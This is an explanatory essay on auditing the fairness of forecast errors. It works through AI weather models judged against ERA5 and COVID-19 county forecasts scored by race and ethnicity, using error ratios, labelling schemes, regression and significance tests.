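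Suppose temperatures typically differ from the seasonal average by 1 kelvin in a tropical country and by 5 kelvins in a mid-latitude one. Forecasting the seasonal average every day will then give RMSEs of about 1 and 5 kelvins. With the mid-latitude country as the reference, the group error ratio is 0.2. The tropical country therefore seems much better served, even though the forecast contains no information specific to the coming week for either country.

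Now suppose a real forecast has errors of 0.9 kelvins in the tropical country and 2.5 kelvins in the mid-latitude one. The raw ratio is 0.36. Divided by the errors from predicting the seasonal average, the errors are 0.9 and 0.5, so the adjusted ratio is 1.8. The forecast is only slightly better than the seasonal average in the tropical country, but it halves the error in the mid-latitude one. The tropical country therefore has a much better forecast by the raw ratio but a much worse one by the adjusted ratio.

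There are physical reasons to expect low skill in the tropics. Keane (2025), in *Mid-Latitude Versus Tropical Scales of Predictability and Their Implications*, explains that rotating systems thousands of kilometres wide dominate mid-latitude weather and are stable enough for computer models to predict usefully for a week or two. Tropical weather depends more on storms tens of kilometres wide, which develop within hours and whose details are mostly unpredictable. ForecastWatch, a company that scores weather forecasts, compared forecasts for 2022 with persistence and found that skill was lowest in the tropics and highest in a strip from the US Midwest to New England and south-east Canada, where the weather changes a lot from day to day.

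The same reasoning explains why Masi and Balestriero's gap grows with time. A forecast for tomorrow has small errors everywhere, and these depend heavily on how well the forecaster knows today's weather. By day ten most of that knowledge is no longer useful, and the error mainly reflects how much the weather varies in each place. Much of the "bias" against rich countries is therefore probably just a result of their more changeable weather.

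### A fairer model or a blurrier one?

Masi and Balestriero found that FuXi, a model from Fudan University, was the fairest of the six from about a week ahead, with the smallest gaps in error between places. RMSE may have favoured FuXi, because the measure penalises a model twice for predicting a storm slightly in the wrong place, once where the storm was forecast and once where it actually was. A model can avoid this by blurring its forecast towards the average.

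The effect on the gaps is easy to calculate for forecasts so far ahead that they contain no information. Let σ be the standard deviation of departures from the seasonal average. A blurred forecast, which predicts the average, has an RMSE of σ. A realistic forecast, which varies as much as real weather but is uncorrelated with it, has a mean squared error of σ² + σ² = 2σ², so its RMSE is about 1.41σ. If σ is 1 kelvin in one country and 5 in the other, the blurred forecast has errors of 1 and 5, and the realistic one has errors of 1.4 and 7.1. Blurring cuts the gap from 5.7 kelvins to 4, which makes the model look fairer. The ratio of the errors stays the same, so an audit that used ratios would be unaffected by the blurring.

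FuXi does seem to blur its forecasts. Decancq and colleagues found that its temperature forecasts for 10 to 15 days ahead varied 25–75% less than ERA5 temperatures over most of the globe, although it did better over land than over oceans. It had the lowest overall RMSE of the models they tested, but its error during extreme heat was 30% higher than its global error. The error of AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts (ECMWF), barely changed. So the model with the smallest gaps may be a poor choice for a country that needs warnings of dangerous heat.

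### Scoring forecasts where there are few observations

Steady tropical temperatures probably explain much of the conflicting results for poor countries, but the choice of recorded outcome may explain some of it too. Mozaffari, Duarte and colleagues (2026), in *The Rise of AI in Weather and Climate Information*, point out that ERA5's complete global coverage gives a false impression that its data are equally good everywhere. Where there are few observations, its values depend more on the conventional weather model that fills them in. The AI models that Masi and Balestriero tested were all trained on ERA5. In a country with few weather stations, a low error may therefore reflect agreement with another weather model more than the accuracy of the forecast.

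A test against African weather stations suggests that this matters. Russo (2026), writing for the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre, reports that Ciira wa Maina and his team in Kenya ran GraphCast and compared its forecasts with readings from more than 100 stations. Errors in temperature and rainfall were about twice as large as is typical for Europe. In Masi and Balestriero's results, however, the same model had smaller errors in poorer countries than in richer ones for forecasts two or more days ahead.

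Stations measure the weather near the ground at one point, whereas Masi and Balestriero looked at air well above the surface, averaged over large grid cells. Hills and coastlines can make a station's reading differ from the average for its grid cell even when the forecast is good. The Kenyan team's result is a good reason to distrust ERA5 as the only reference for Africa, but it doesn't show how much Masi and Balestriero's ratios would have changed if they had used stations.

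The problem is worse for rain. Mozaffari and colleagues explain that ERA5's rainfall comes from its underlying model's physics and not directly from measurements. *Improving global precipitation forecasts with an AI weather model* (2026) finds that ERA5 has too much light rain and too little heavy rain compared with a satellite-based record, both in and outside the tropics. A model that reproduced ERA5 perfectly would have zero error against ERA5 but would still understate the downpours that cause floods.

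In a revised abstract for *Global inequalities in weather forecasts*, Linsenmeier and Shrader attribute the gap in forecast accuracy between rich and poor countries to two causes. The weather in some regions is inherently harder to predict, and poorer countries have fewer weather stations, which report less often, and fewer radiosondes, the instruments that balloons carry into the atmosphere. Governments could fix only the second cause.

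Researchers could settle much of the disagreement by scoring one set of forecasts in several ways. Masi and Balestriero mention a suitable alternative to RMSE, the anomaly correlation coefficient, which measures how well forecast departures from normal match the actual ones, regardless of how large those departures are. Calculating it for each income class would show how much of their result comes from steady tropical temperatures. Repeating the comparison with station readings would show how much comes from ERA5. I suspect the choice of measure matters more for forecasts a week ahead, and the choice of reference data more for forecasts of tomorrow's weather.

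### Do the gains from AI reach poorer regions?

An AI model can improve forecasts everywhere and still worsen the error ratio between poor and rich countries, so studies of who gains from AI don't necessarily show who has the better forecast.

*Whose weather is it?* (Olivetti and Messori, 2025) compared AIFS with IFS, ECMWF's conventional model, on temperature, wind and extremes of both, using ERA5 as the recorded outcome. It counted the places where AIFS had the lower RMSE. Its first fairness criterion was that improvement should be equally likely in low-, middle- and high-income places. Its second was that income and population density should not predict improvement after accounting for other factors, such as latitude and elevation. AIFS did better than IFS across most regions and income groups, but it did not fully meet either criterion. On average it worked best in densely populated,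 high-income areas.

*Does better mean better forecasts for everyone?* (Ben Bouallègue, Janoušek and Olivetti, 2025) later found a weaker link with income. It scored both models' surface temperature forecasts for the summer of 2025 against ECMWF's own analysis of the weather. AIFS was more accurate in more than half of the places in both hemispheres. In the north, altitude seemed to matter most, with AIFS doing better over low-lying land, perhaps because more observations come from there. The weak link with income seemed to follow the model's performance over land in general. But the paper covered only the mid-latitudes, which leaves out most of the world's poorest countries. Both comparisons also count an improvement of a hundredth of a degree the same as one of two degrees.

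*Suitable Measures for the Potential Operational Utility of AI NWP Rainfall Forecasts* (2026) reports that two AI models, GraphCast and FGN, were typically about 5% better than IFS at forecasting African rainfall. It used a score based on the continuous ranked probability score, which is equivalent to averaging pinball loss over every quantile level. Gains reached 7–10% in eastern and southern Africa in some seasons but only 3–5% in the Congo Basin, where observations are sparse and AI models start from the same poor estimate of current weather as conventional models. These figures show that Africa benefits, but we also need to know how much the same models improve European forecasts to tell whether Africa is catching up with Europe.

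*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (2025) describes Global MetNet, an AI system that predicts rain over the next few hours. According to the paper, its forecasts for the tropics and the Global South are about as good as, and often better than, those of ECMWF's conventional model for the mid-latitudes and the Global North, which "effectively eliminates the gap" in some conditions. This compares the new system in poorer regions with the old one in richer regions. People in richer regions can use the new system too, so a group error ratio would have to compare Global MetNet's errors in both places.

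The error measure can also influence who benefits before anyone audits the forecasts, because developers usually train AI weather models to minimise average error over the whole globe. Decancq and colleagues argue that this puts the tropics at a disadvantage, because temperatures vary less there, so errors are smaller and a model gains less by reducing them. Dividing errors by local variability during training would give the tropics more weight. Olivetti and Messori likewise trace many disparities in AI models to design choices, such as weighting, that developers could change. Mozaffari and colleagues argue that minimising the global average favours regions with plenty of observations, but this is less convincing because ERA5 supplies a value for every grid cell, however few stations are nearby.

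Even a well-adjusted ratio is of limited use if it is based on the wrong error. *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access* (2026), which uses the Indian monsoon as its case, criticises the usual focus on quantities such as geopotential high in the atmosphere and on regions outside the tropics, where most conventional models were developed. A farmer deciding when to sow needs to know when the rains will start, so the relevant error is the number of days by which the forecast misses the start of the monsoon. A farmer who relies on a forecast that is a week too early could lose the seed.

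## How are forecast errors assigned to demographic and geographic groups?

A COVID-19 forecast for a county covers everyone who lives there, so it has no separate error for Black, Hispanic or White residents. To calculate one, researchers would need forecasts and case counts for each group, and many US counties never collected case counts by race. Auditors therefore start with the county's overall error and relate it to the makeup of the population.

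Researchers have assigned forecast errors to groups in four ways: labelling each county by its majority group, labelling it by its largest group, sorting counties into quarters by a group's share of the population, and using regression to estimate how the error changes with that share. The choice of method can change which group seems to have the worse forecasts.

Errors are simpler to assign to geographic groups, because each error already belongs to a place. The CDC, for example, classifies every county on a six-level scale from highly urban to rural, so an auditor can compare errors across the levels directly.

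### Majority and plurality labels

A majority label goes to a group with at least half of a county's population, while a plurality label goes to the group with the largest share, even if that is less than half. Smolyak and colleagues give the example of a county that is 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Hispanic. No group has a majority, so the county counts as "Non-White" under their majority scheme but "White" under the plurality scheme.

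A county where White residents are the largest group but not a majority is Non-White under majority labels and White under plurality labels. Switching from majority to plurality labels therefore moves it from the numerator of the group error ratio to the denominator. Suppose this county has an error of 6 cases per 1,000 residents and two others have errors of 3. One of the others is 80% White, and the other is 40% Black, 35% White and 25% Hispanic. With majority labels, the two Non-White counties average 4.5 and the White county has 3, so the ratio is 1.5. With plurality labels, the two White counties average 4.5 and the Black county has 3, so the ratio is 0.67.

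In Smolyak and colleagues' largest sample, of about 1,930 counties, 125 had no majority group. Comparing their counts for the two schemes shows that under plurality labels 79 of these became White, 24 Black, 17 Hispanic and 5 Asian, so nearly two thirds of these "Non-White" counties joined the White reference group.

Majority labels also leave Asian residents without a group of their own. *Auditing the Fairness of COVID-19 Forecast Hub's Case Prediction Models* (Abrar, Awasthi and colleagues, 2024) points out that no US county has an Asian majority. Plurality labels create an Asian group, but it has only a handful of counties.

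### Does correcting case counts make forecasts fairer?

Smolyak and colleagues used both kinds of label when they compared models trained on official case counts, which missed many infections, with models trained on corrected counts. Each model predicted a county's future cases from three recent days of counts.

One correction method works backwards from deaths:

corrected cases = later deaths ÷ (fatality rate × age factor).

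The fatality rate comes from South Korea, which tested widely. The age factor is above one for counties with older populations than South Korea's. If the rate is 1% and the factor is 1.5, then 30 deaths imply 30 ÷ 0.015 = 2,000 cases. The other method uses both cases and deaths to estimate how infections rose and fell, assuming that the share of infected people who die stays constant.

The table shows how the ratios for two-week forecasts changed when the researchers replaced official counts with corrected ones. White counties are the reference group.

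| Correction and period (2020) | Label | Black counties | Hispanic counties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cases and deaths, March to November | Majority | Below 1, then closer to 1 | Below 1, then further from 1 |
| | Plurality | About 0.5, then closer to 1 | Below 1, then above 1 |
| Deaths only, 7 April to 22 May | Majority | Below 1, then above 1 | Below 1, then lower |
| | Plurality | Above 1, then higher | Above 1, then below 1 |
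| Deaths only, 24 April to 15 June | Majority | Near or above 1, then higher | Below 1, then closer to 1 |
| | Plurality | Above 1, then higher | About 0.5, then 1.5 to 2 |

Smolyak and colleagues conclude that the method based on cases and deaths generally maintained or improved fairness, while the method based only on deaths often made it worse. Their conclusion about the cases-and-deaths method fits the results for Black counties better than those for Hispanic counties, whose one- and two-week ratios moved further from one.

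In the April-to-May test, the labeling rule changed which groups had larger errors. Before any correction, the same two-week forecasts had smaller errors in Black and Hispanic counties than in White ones when counties were labeled by majority, and larger errors when they were labeled by plurality. But the groups were small enough that a few counties can decide the result. Of the 226 counties in the sample, 11 had a Black majority and 8 had a Hispanic majority. Labeling by plurality raised these numbers to 20 and 14 and added 26 counties to the White group.

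The interpretation of the table's last row also depends on how one measures distance from parity. Smolyak and colleagues describe the ratio's change from about 0.5 to between 1.5 and 2 as a small decrease in fairness, because its distance from one grew from 0.5 to as much as 1. The absolute logarithm of the ratio was 0.69 before the correction and between 0.41 and 0.69 after it, so by that measure fairness stayed the same or improved. Either way, the larger errors moved from the White counties to the Hispanic ones.

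The ratios before and after correction are also hard to compare. Smolyak and colleagues scored the models trained on corrected counts against corrected counts, and the other models against official counts. A change in the ratio can therefore come from the change in recorded outcomes as well as from the new forecasts. Separating the two effects would require scoring both sets of forecasts against the same outcomes.

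### Quartiles of counties

Tsai and colleagues audited their own model, the Google-Harvard COVID-19 Public Forecasting Model. Instead of labelling counties, they ranked them by one characteristic at a time, such as median income, age, gender, population density or the share of residents from a racial group, and divided each ranking into quartiles. They then compared the average percentage error across the quartiles and found "no major concerns". The model did not use race or gender to make its forecasts, but Tsai and colleagues argue that developers should still check errors by race and gender in such cases.

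Quartiles avoid tiny groups, since each one contains more than 700 counties. They also work for characteristics like income, for which a "majority" makes no sense, and they let a mixed county belong to more than one group. The median US county is about 2% Black and 5% Hispanic, so the county that is 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Hispanic would almost certainly be in the top quartile for both Black and Hispanic share. Its error would count in both comparisons.

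The drawback is that a top quartile can contain few members of the group it is supposed to represent. Only about a third of counties have more than 1% Asian residents, and the average share is 1.5%, so the top quartile for Asian share must start between 1% and 6%. It must therefore include many counties that are more than 90% non-Asian. Even very poor forecasts in the few counties with large Asian populations might barely change the quartile's average error.

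The choice of error measure may also have made the Google-Harvard model look fairer. Tsai and colleagues divided errors by the total number of COVID-19 deaths in each county, because they considered deaths less likely than cases to go uncounted in poorer places. But this makes forecasts look better where more people have died. If two counties of 100,000 residents have had 200 and 100 deaths, and both forecasts are off by 20 deaths, the errors are 10% and 20%. Since the pandemic killed Black and Hispanic Americans at higher rates, dividing by deaths probably reduced the apparent errors in their communities.

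Tsai and colleagues give no errors by quartile in the article and don't say how large a difference would have worried them. Their finding is therefore weak evidence that the model served all groups equally well.

### Regression on population shares

Regression uses each county's full population mix. The analyst fits a formula that predicts the error from the Black, Hispanic and Asian shares, along with other characteristics of the county and the forecast. The coefficient for Hispanic share estimates how the error changes as the Hispanic share rises and the White share falls by the same amount, with everything else in the formula held constant.

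Abrar and colleagues used this method in the published version of their audit of the US COVID-19 Forecast Hub. The 36 teams' forecasts for 3,067 counties gave them about 1.5 million errors, measured as pinball loss per resident. A few enormous errors would have dominated the results, so they dropped the largest 1% and took the square root of the rest. In simplified form, their model is

log(expected √loss) = a + b₁ × Hispanic share + b₂ × Black share + b₃ × Asian share + other factors.

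The other factors include the state, the share of residents aged 65 and over, several health conditions, the type of forecasting model, the stage of the pandemic and the forecast horizon. Abrar and colleagues report each coefficient b as exp(b), which multiplies the expected square root of the loss. The values were 1.216 for Hispanic share, 0.976 for Black share and 0.515 for Asian share. A separate regression on urbanization gave 1.065 for the least urban counties relative to large metropolitan areas.

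### What does a coefficient of 1.216 mean?

According to Abrar and colleagues, errors rise by about 21.6% "for every 1% increase" in a county's Hispanic population. This can't be right, because such increases would compound. A county that was half Hispanic would have an error about 18,000 times (1.216⁵⁰) as large as that of a similar county with no Hispanic residents.

The coefficient almost certainly describes a change in Hispanic share from 0 to 100%. The article calls the shares percentages without specifying whether the model stores them as numbers from 0 to 1 or from 0 to 100, but its summary of the results omits "per 1%" and describes errors as 21.6% higher for Hispanic populations. The audit's dashboard also supports this reading. It labels each county by its largest racial or ethnic group and calculates ordinary group error ratios. The median Hispanic-to-White error ratios are 1.28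 and 1.59 for the two models that Abrar and colleagues use as examples.

The ratio also has to be squared, because it compares square roots of the loss. If the square root of the loss is 1.216 times as large, the loss is about 1.216² = 1.48 times as large. This is approximate, because the square of an average isn't the average of the squares, but it works well if errors are about equally spread out in proportion to their size. The table converts the published coefficients.

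| Characteristic | Published coefficient | Approximate ratio of losses | Ratio of losses for a share 10 points higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hispanic share | 1.216 | 1.48 | 1.04 |
| Black share | 0.976 | 0.95 | 0.995 |
| Asian share | 0.515 | 0.27 | 0.88 |
| Small and medium metropolitan counties | 1.027 | 1.05 | |
| Least urban counties | 1.065 | 1.13 | |

For the county that is 40% White, 30% Black and 30% Hispanic, the model predicts that the square root of the loss is 1.216^0.3 × 0.976^0.3 = 1.05 times that of an otherwise similar all-White county, which makes the loss itself about 11% larger. Under a plurality label, the same county would count as White.

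The last column of the table is the most realistic guide, because few counties are made up almost entirely of one minority group. The Asian coefficient in particular is an extrapolation, because it describes an all-Asian county and no county is even half Asian.

Abrar and colleagues say in their abstract that minority groups often have higher errors, but the regression shows this on average only for Hispanic share. The statement better fits their first preprint, from May 2024, in which they compared majority labels, plurality labels and population shares. There they reported that errors were often higher for minority groups whichever method they used.

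### What the regression leaves out

Because the regression controls for state, it mainly compares counties within the same state. If Hispanic Americans tend to live in states with poor forecasts, the regression attributes that part of the disparity to the states, whereas a group error ratio would include it. The ratio is therefore a better measure of how well forecasts serve Hispanic counties as they are, while the regression is better for testing whether Hispanic share predicts larger errors among otherwise similar counties.

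Abrar and colleagues also left urbanization out of the regression on race. Asian Americans live mostly in and around large cities, where errors are smaller, so city size may explain part of their low coefficient. It can't explain much if the urbanization coefficients are roughly right, because even the least urban counties had only slightly larger errors than the big cities.

Dropping the largest 1% of errors makes the estimates more stable but could hide a serious disparity. If most of those errors occurred in one group's counties, the regression would understate the size of that group's forecast errors.

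The results omit Native Americans because they make up less than 1% of the population in 79% of counties. The formula includes only the Hispanic, Black and Asian shares, so it in effect puts Native American residents in the reference group with White residents. Labeling counties or grouping them into quartiles could at least have identified the few where many Native Americans live.

### Forecasts further ahead

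The differences between groups shrank as the forecast horizon increased. The table gives the published coefficients, which again apply to the square root of the loss.

| Forecast horizon | Hispanic share | Black share | Asian share | Least urban counties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7 days | 1.298 | 0.937 | 0.228 | 1.133 |
| 14 days | 1.246 | 0.969 | 0.377 | 1.091 |
| 21 days | 1.185 | 0.987 | 0.613 | 1.049 |
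| 28 days | 1.168 | 1.000 | 0.799 | 1.020 |

Abrar and colleagues suggest that the difficulty of forecasting at longer horizons outweighs the effect of biased data and makes errors more similar across groups.

But more equal ratios don't necessarily mean smaller gaps, because errors grew everywhere. If the seven-day loss of an all-White county is 1, the loss of an all-Hispanic county is about 1.68, a gap of 0.68. Across all counties, the square root of the loss was 1.3 times as large at 28 days as at seven, so the White county's loss rises to about 1.69. The Hispanic county's rises to about 2.31, a gap of 0.62. The ratio falls from 1.68 to 1.36, but the forecast is still worse for the Hispanic county by nearly as many cases per resident.

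The results varied much more between stages of the pandemic. Abrar and colleagues divided the study period into seven phases, using the peaks and troughs in cases. In the earliest phase, the coefficient for Black share was 2.13, meaning much larger errors than for White share, but by the fifth it had fallen to 0.575. For Hispanic share, it started at 2.018 and later dropped slightly below one. The overall figure of 0.976 for Black share therefore averages periods of large disadvantage and large advantage, and does not mean that forecasts served Black and White counties about equally well throughout. The Asian coefficient ranged from 0.111 to 4.871, which probably reflects the extrapolation to an all-Asian county more than the forecasts.

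The coefficient for Hispanic share was also higher among models without data on people's movements (1.312) than among models with such data (1.185). This suggests movement data might help, but the models came from different teams and differed in other ways. A better test would be to train the same model with and without the data.

### The error of a county and the error for its residents

All four methods describe counties, so their results don't necessarily hold for the individuals who live there. Drawing conclusions about individuals from averages over places is called the ecological fallacy.

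Suppose a county is 60% Black, its forecast is 500 cases and it records 600. A majority label assigns the 100-case error to the Black group. But all the extra cases might have been among White residents, and a separate forecast for Black residents could have been exactly right. A county with no error could also have had 100 more cases than expected among Black residents and 100 fewer among White residents.

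Regression avoids labeling each county by group, but interpreting its coefficients can still involve the ecological fallacy. For example, counties with many Hispanic residents might tend to have understaffed health departments that report cases erratically. Their forecasts would be poor, and the coefficient for Hispanic share would be above one. Yet the White residents of those counties would depend on the same poor forecasts, while the Hispanic residents of other counties would have good ones.

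The county methods are partly defensible if a bad forecast does harm by leading a county to act at the wrong time, because the harm then depends on the quality of the forecast for the place where people live, not on whose cases it missed. Even then, weighting each county's error by its number of Black residents, and separately by its number of White residents, would be better than giving the county a single label.

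The two approaches can give very different results. Suppose a county of 10,000 people is 60% Black and 40% White and has an error of 6 cases per 1,000. Another has a million people, is 20% Black and 80% White, and has an error of 3. With majority labels, the ratio is 6 ÷ 3 = 2. But the large county has 200,000 Black residents and the small one only 6,000. The average Black resident lives with an error of

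(6,000 × 6 + 200,000 × 3) ÷ 206,000 = 3.09.

The same calculation for White residents gives 3.01, so the ratio is 1.02. The labels make forecasts for Black residents look twice as bad as those for White residents, even though nearly all the Black residents live in the same county as most of the White residents and share its forecast. Weighting by residents still assumes that a bad forecast harms everyone in a county equally, which may be wrong if some residents depend more on public testing or hospitals.

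### Redrawing the boundaries

The results can also change with the size or borders of the areas. Lettich, Nascimento and colleagues (2026) discuss this as the modifiable areal unit problem in *Assessing Predictive Models for Fairness Based on Activity-Space Patterns*.

A hypothetical square city has four districts of 10,000 people each. The two northern districts are 70% Black and 30% White, and the two southern ones are 20% Black and 80% White. The forecast is 30 cases too high in the northwestern district, 30 too low in the northeastern one, and 10 too high in each southern one. The table shows the result if officials keep the four districts, merge them into northern and southern counties, or merge them into western and eastern counties. The forecast for each merged county is the sum of its districts' forecasts.

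| Areas | Error in mostly Black areas, per 1,000 | Error in mostly White areas, per 1,000 | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four districts | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| North and south | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| West and east | No such areas | 2 and 1 | None |

With four districts, the forecast looks three times as bad for Black areas. In the northern county, the two errors cancel, so the Black area seems to have a perfect forecast. The western and eastern counties are each 55% White, so there is no Black area to compare. The residents, cases and district forecasts are the same in all three rows.

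An auditor who wanted a good result could merge badly served areas with well-served neighbours, which Lettich and colleagues warn can dilute the evidence of unfairness. They describe one remedy, from Xie and colleagues, which divides the map in many different ways, measures how much a classifier's performance varies between areas in each, and averages the results.

That works when the data come with exact locations, but Tsai and colleagues explain that most states reported COVID-19 cases by county, not by zip code. Smaller areas would also have had noisier counts, and people would have crossed their borders more often, which undermines the common assumption that everyone in an area mixes evenly. Larger areas can hide local trends. In June 2020, falling cases in New York brought down the national total while cases in Florida and Arizona were growing exponentially. For the United States, Tsai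 and colleagues built state and county models but checked fairness only by county, because states are too similar in their population mix.

County borders are fixed in advance, so nobody can draw them to make a forecast look better. County health departments also act within these borders. But an audit by county can't detect a forecast that works well for one side of a city and badly for the other.

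### Grouping people by where they go

Most methods assign each person to a single address. Someone who lives in one county and works in another is affected by both counties' forecasts, and people who live on the same street may spend their days in very different places.

Lettich and colleagues propose grouping people by the places they visit regularly. Their method detects stops, which in their tests meant staying within 50 metres for at least ten minutes. It then lays a grid over the map and keeps, for each person, up to eight cells where they stopped on the most days. People who share a combination of cells form a group, even if the cells are far apart. In one of the paper's examples, the people in a group regularly visit a certain place of worship, a discount supermarket and a residential block. A bank's algorithm approves loans for 40% of them and 60% of everyone else, although it has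 no information about religion or income.

To reduce the boundary problem, the researchers used 40 grids. The cells ranged from 50 metres to a kilometre wide, and the researchers placed each size in five positions. They tested the method on the simulated movements of 100,000 people in Atlanta over ten days. In the standard test, they picked about 400 people who visited the same two areas and changed their outcomes so that their rate of favourable decisions differed from everyone else's by 40 percentage points.

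With the results from all the grids combined, the method detected the unfairness in 99.8% of 1,000 simulated datasets. On average it found 93% of the affected people, but only 19% of the people it flagged were affected (roughly 370 of 1,900). Small cells identified the affected people more precisely, while larger cells were better at detecting that there was unfairness. The method therefore seems more useful for detecting unfairness than for identifying who has been treated unfairly.

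The method compares decisions rather than errors, so it doesn't produce a group error ratio. One could adapt the idea to forecasts by averaging the errors of the places where a person spends time, weighted by the time spent in each. For someone who spends three quarters of the week in a county with an error of 2 cases per 1,000 and the rest in a county with an error of 6, the average is 0.75 × 2 + 0.25 × 6 = 3 cases per 1,000. An auditor could then compare these averages between groups.

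This would need detailed records of real people's movements. Abrar and colleagues note that such data tend to underrepresent older people and Black communities. An audit that relied on these data could therefore miss some of the people it was meant to protect.

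## How close to one must the ratio be?

Researchers have not agreed on a number, and they have used two standards. The first, which Awasthi and colleagues call soft error parity, requires the ratio of average errors to be close to one. The second, which they call hard error parity, requires that a statistical test find no difference between the groups' errors.

A forecast can meet either standard and fail the other, because the ratio measures the size of a disparity, while a test result also depends on the amount of data. A test can miss a disparity of almost two to one when a group has six counties, and can detect a 3% disparity when there are tens of thousands of errors.

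### The error parity test

Gursoy and Kakadiaris designed a test for strict error parity, which concerns the whole distribution of errors. The auditor first chooses an error measure. If several are plausible, Gursoy and Kakadiaris recommend repeating the analysis with each.

The next step is the k-sample Anderson-Darling test, which compares any number of groups at once. At every error size x, the test compares the share of each group's errors that fall below x. If the groups have the same error distribution, these shares should differ only by chance. The test adds up the squared differences and gives extra weight to the two ends of the distribution, where the rare, very large errors are. If the result is not statistically significant, Gursoy and Kakadiaris declare the forecast fair. If it is significant, at least one group differs from the others, but the auditor doesn't yet know which one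 or how.

An auditor can use permutation tests to judge how close to one the ratio must be. For each pair of groups, the auditor compares the errors' mean, variance, skewness (whether the long tail is on the high or the low side) and kurtosis (how prone the errors are to extreme values). The auditor then shuffles the group labels at random thousands of times, recalculating the differences each time. The p-value is the share of shuffles that give a difference at least as large as the real one. For example, if 30 of 10,000 shuffles do so, the p-value is 0.003.

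Gursoy and Kakadiaris chose this method because the usual tests make assumptions that forecast errors often violate, such as that errors are normally distributed with the same variance in every group. They also knew of no standard test for comparing skewness or kurtosis.

### COVID-19 forecasts in 2021

Their case study used weekly county forecasts for 2021 from four teams (Columbia University, Facebook, Johns Hopkins and the University of Virginia) and from an ensemble, which combines many teams' forecasts. They labelled a county White if its non-Hispanic White share was above the national figure of just under 60%. This gave 2,494 White counties and 648 non-White ones. They dropped every week in which a county recorded fewer than 100 new cases, which left at least 44,000 errors per model. They measured error as the signed percentage error and shuffled the labels 100,000 times.

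The table shows their results. The last column follows from the others, because the mean squared error equals the square of the average error plus the square of the standard deviation.

| Model | Average error, White | Average error, non-White | Standard deviation, White | Standard deviation, non-White | RMSE ratio, non-White to White |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Columbia | −9% | −6% | 40% | 46% | 1.13 |
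| Facebook | −30% | −16% | 39% | 46% | 0.99 |
| Johns Hopkins | 0% | 6% | 59% | 112% | 1.90 |
| Virginia | 0% | 3% | 55% | 66% | 1.20 |
| Ensemble | −10% | −6% | 33% | 36% | 1.06 |

All five models failed the Anderson-Darling test at the 1% level. In every model, forecasts ran significantly lower in White counties than in non-White ones. Errors varied significantly more in non-White counties in every model except Virginia's. Skewness differed significantly between the two groups only in the ensemble. Kurtosis did not differ significantly in any model, even though the Johns Hopkins figures were 940 and 1,550.

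The Facebook model has a ratio of almost exactly one and still fails the test. Its forecasts were much too low in White counties and more erratic in non-White ones, and the two faults happen to produce nearly the same RMSE.

Gursoy and Kakadiaris say that most of the differences in variability, though significant, are small and may not matter. They also acknowledge that the recorded case counts were not equally accurate everywhere, that the county labels are debatable, and that another error measure might suit COVID-19 policy better. They present the study as a reason for further research, not as conclusive evidence.

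They also mention the dropped weeks as a limitation, and dropping them may have affected the main result. Suppose a county usually has about 100 cases a week. A week with a forecast of 80 and 120 recorded cases stays in the data, but a week with a forecast of 120 and 80 recorded cases is dropped. The filter therefore makes forecasts look too low, especially in small counties. If more of the White counties are small, the filter could produce part of the difference in average error.

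The permutation step also has a weakness, because shuffling assumes that the two groups' errors are interchangeable and auditors reach this step only after the Anderson-Darling test has indicated that they aren't. In *Evaluating Fairness Using Permutation Tests*, DiCiccio, Vasudevan and colleagues (2020) simulated a classifier with the same false negative rate in two groups, one with 80% positive cases and the other with 20%. A permutation test at the 5% level wrongly detected a difference in 12% of the simulations. That share fell to 4.9% when they divided each difference by an estimate of its standard error.

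For the Johns Hopkins model, whose errors vary much more in the smaller group, a permutation test of the means at the 1% level would give a false alarm about 6% of the time. Given the number of errors, the differences in the table are probably too large to be explained by this flaw.

### The tests in later audits

Awasthi and colleagues used analysis of variance (ANOVA), which checks whether the group averages differ more than the variation among counties within each group would explain. They followed it with Tukey's test, which compares every pair of groups and sets a stricter standard to allow for the number of pairs. Both tests compare only averages and assume that errors vary by the same amount in every group.

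Smolyak and colleagues used the Mann-Whitney test because the forecast errors were not normally distributed. The test ranks all the counties in two groups by error and checks whether one group tends to rank higher. Very large errors have little influence, since the county with the largest error gets the same rank whether its error is slightly or much larger than the next largest.

The three approaches can disagree. One of the forecasts described earlier is off by 10 cases every week, and the other is off by 1 case in nine weeks out of ten and by 91 in the tenth. With plenty of data, the three approaches would give the following results for these forecasts.

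| Test | What it compares | Result |
|---|---|---|
| ANOVA with Tukey's test | Averages | No difference, because both averages are 10 |
| Mann-Whitney | Ranks | The steady forecast has the larger error in 90% of pairings |
| Anderson-Darling | Whole distributions | The distributions differ |

ANOVA fits a group error ratio best because both compare averages. A significant Mann-Whitney result does not show that the ratio differs from one. In this example, it makes the steady forecast look worse, even though the other forecast occasionally fails badly.

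### How uncertain is a ratio?

A confidence interval shows both the size of the disparity and the uncertainty about it. For a ratio, the calculation is easiest with logarithms. Let m be a group's average error, s the standard deviation of its counties' errors and n its number of counties. The average has a standard error of s ÷ √n. A small change in a logarithm is approximately a proportional change, so the logarithm of the average has a standard error of about s ÷ (m√n). If the two groups are independent, their variances add:

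- variance of log(ratio) ≈ (s ÷ m)² ÷ n for group G + (s ÷ m)² ÷ n for the reference group,
- F = exp(1.96 × √variance),
- 95% interval = from ratio ÷ F to ratio × F.

Suppose the standard deviation equals the mean in both groups, so that s ÷ m is one. Awasthi and colleagues had data on 6 Asian, 127 Black and 2,825 White counties. For the Asian counties, the variance is 1/6 + 1/2,825 = 0.167 and F is 2.2, so a measured ratio of one would be compatible with true ratios from 0.45 to 2.2. For the Black counties, the variance is 1/127 + 1/2,825 = 0.0082 and F is 1.2, so the range is 0.84 to 1.2. The number of White counties hardly matters, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the smaller group.

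The assumption about the standard deviation is reasonable but rough. In Gursoy and Kakadiaris's data, the standard deviation of the absolute percentage errors for single weeks ranged from 0.6 to 1.8 times the mean, depending on the model. A county's average over many weeks should vary less. On the other hand, 1.96 is too small a multiplier for a group of six. The usual correction for small samples raises F from 2.2 to about 2.9.

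Even six counties can be enough to detect a very large disparity. Before any correction, the ratio for Asian counties was 0.19, with an approximate interval of 0.08 to 0.42, so their errors were almost certainly smaller than those of White counties.

### Why "no significant difference" does not mean equal

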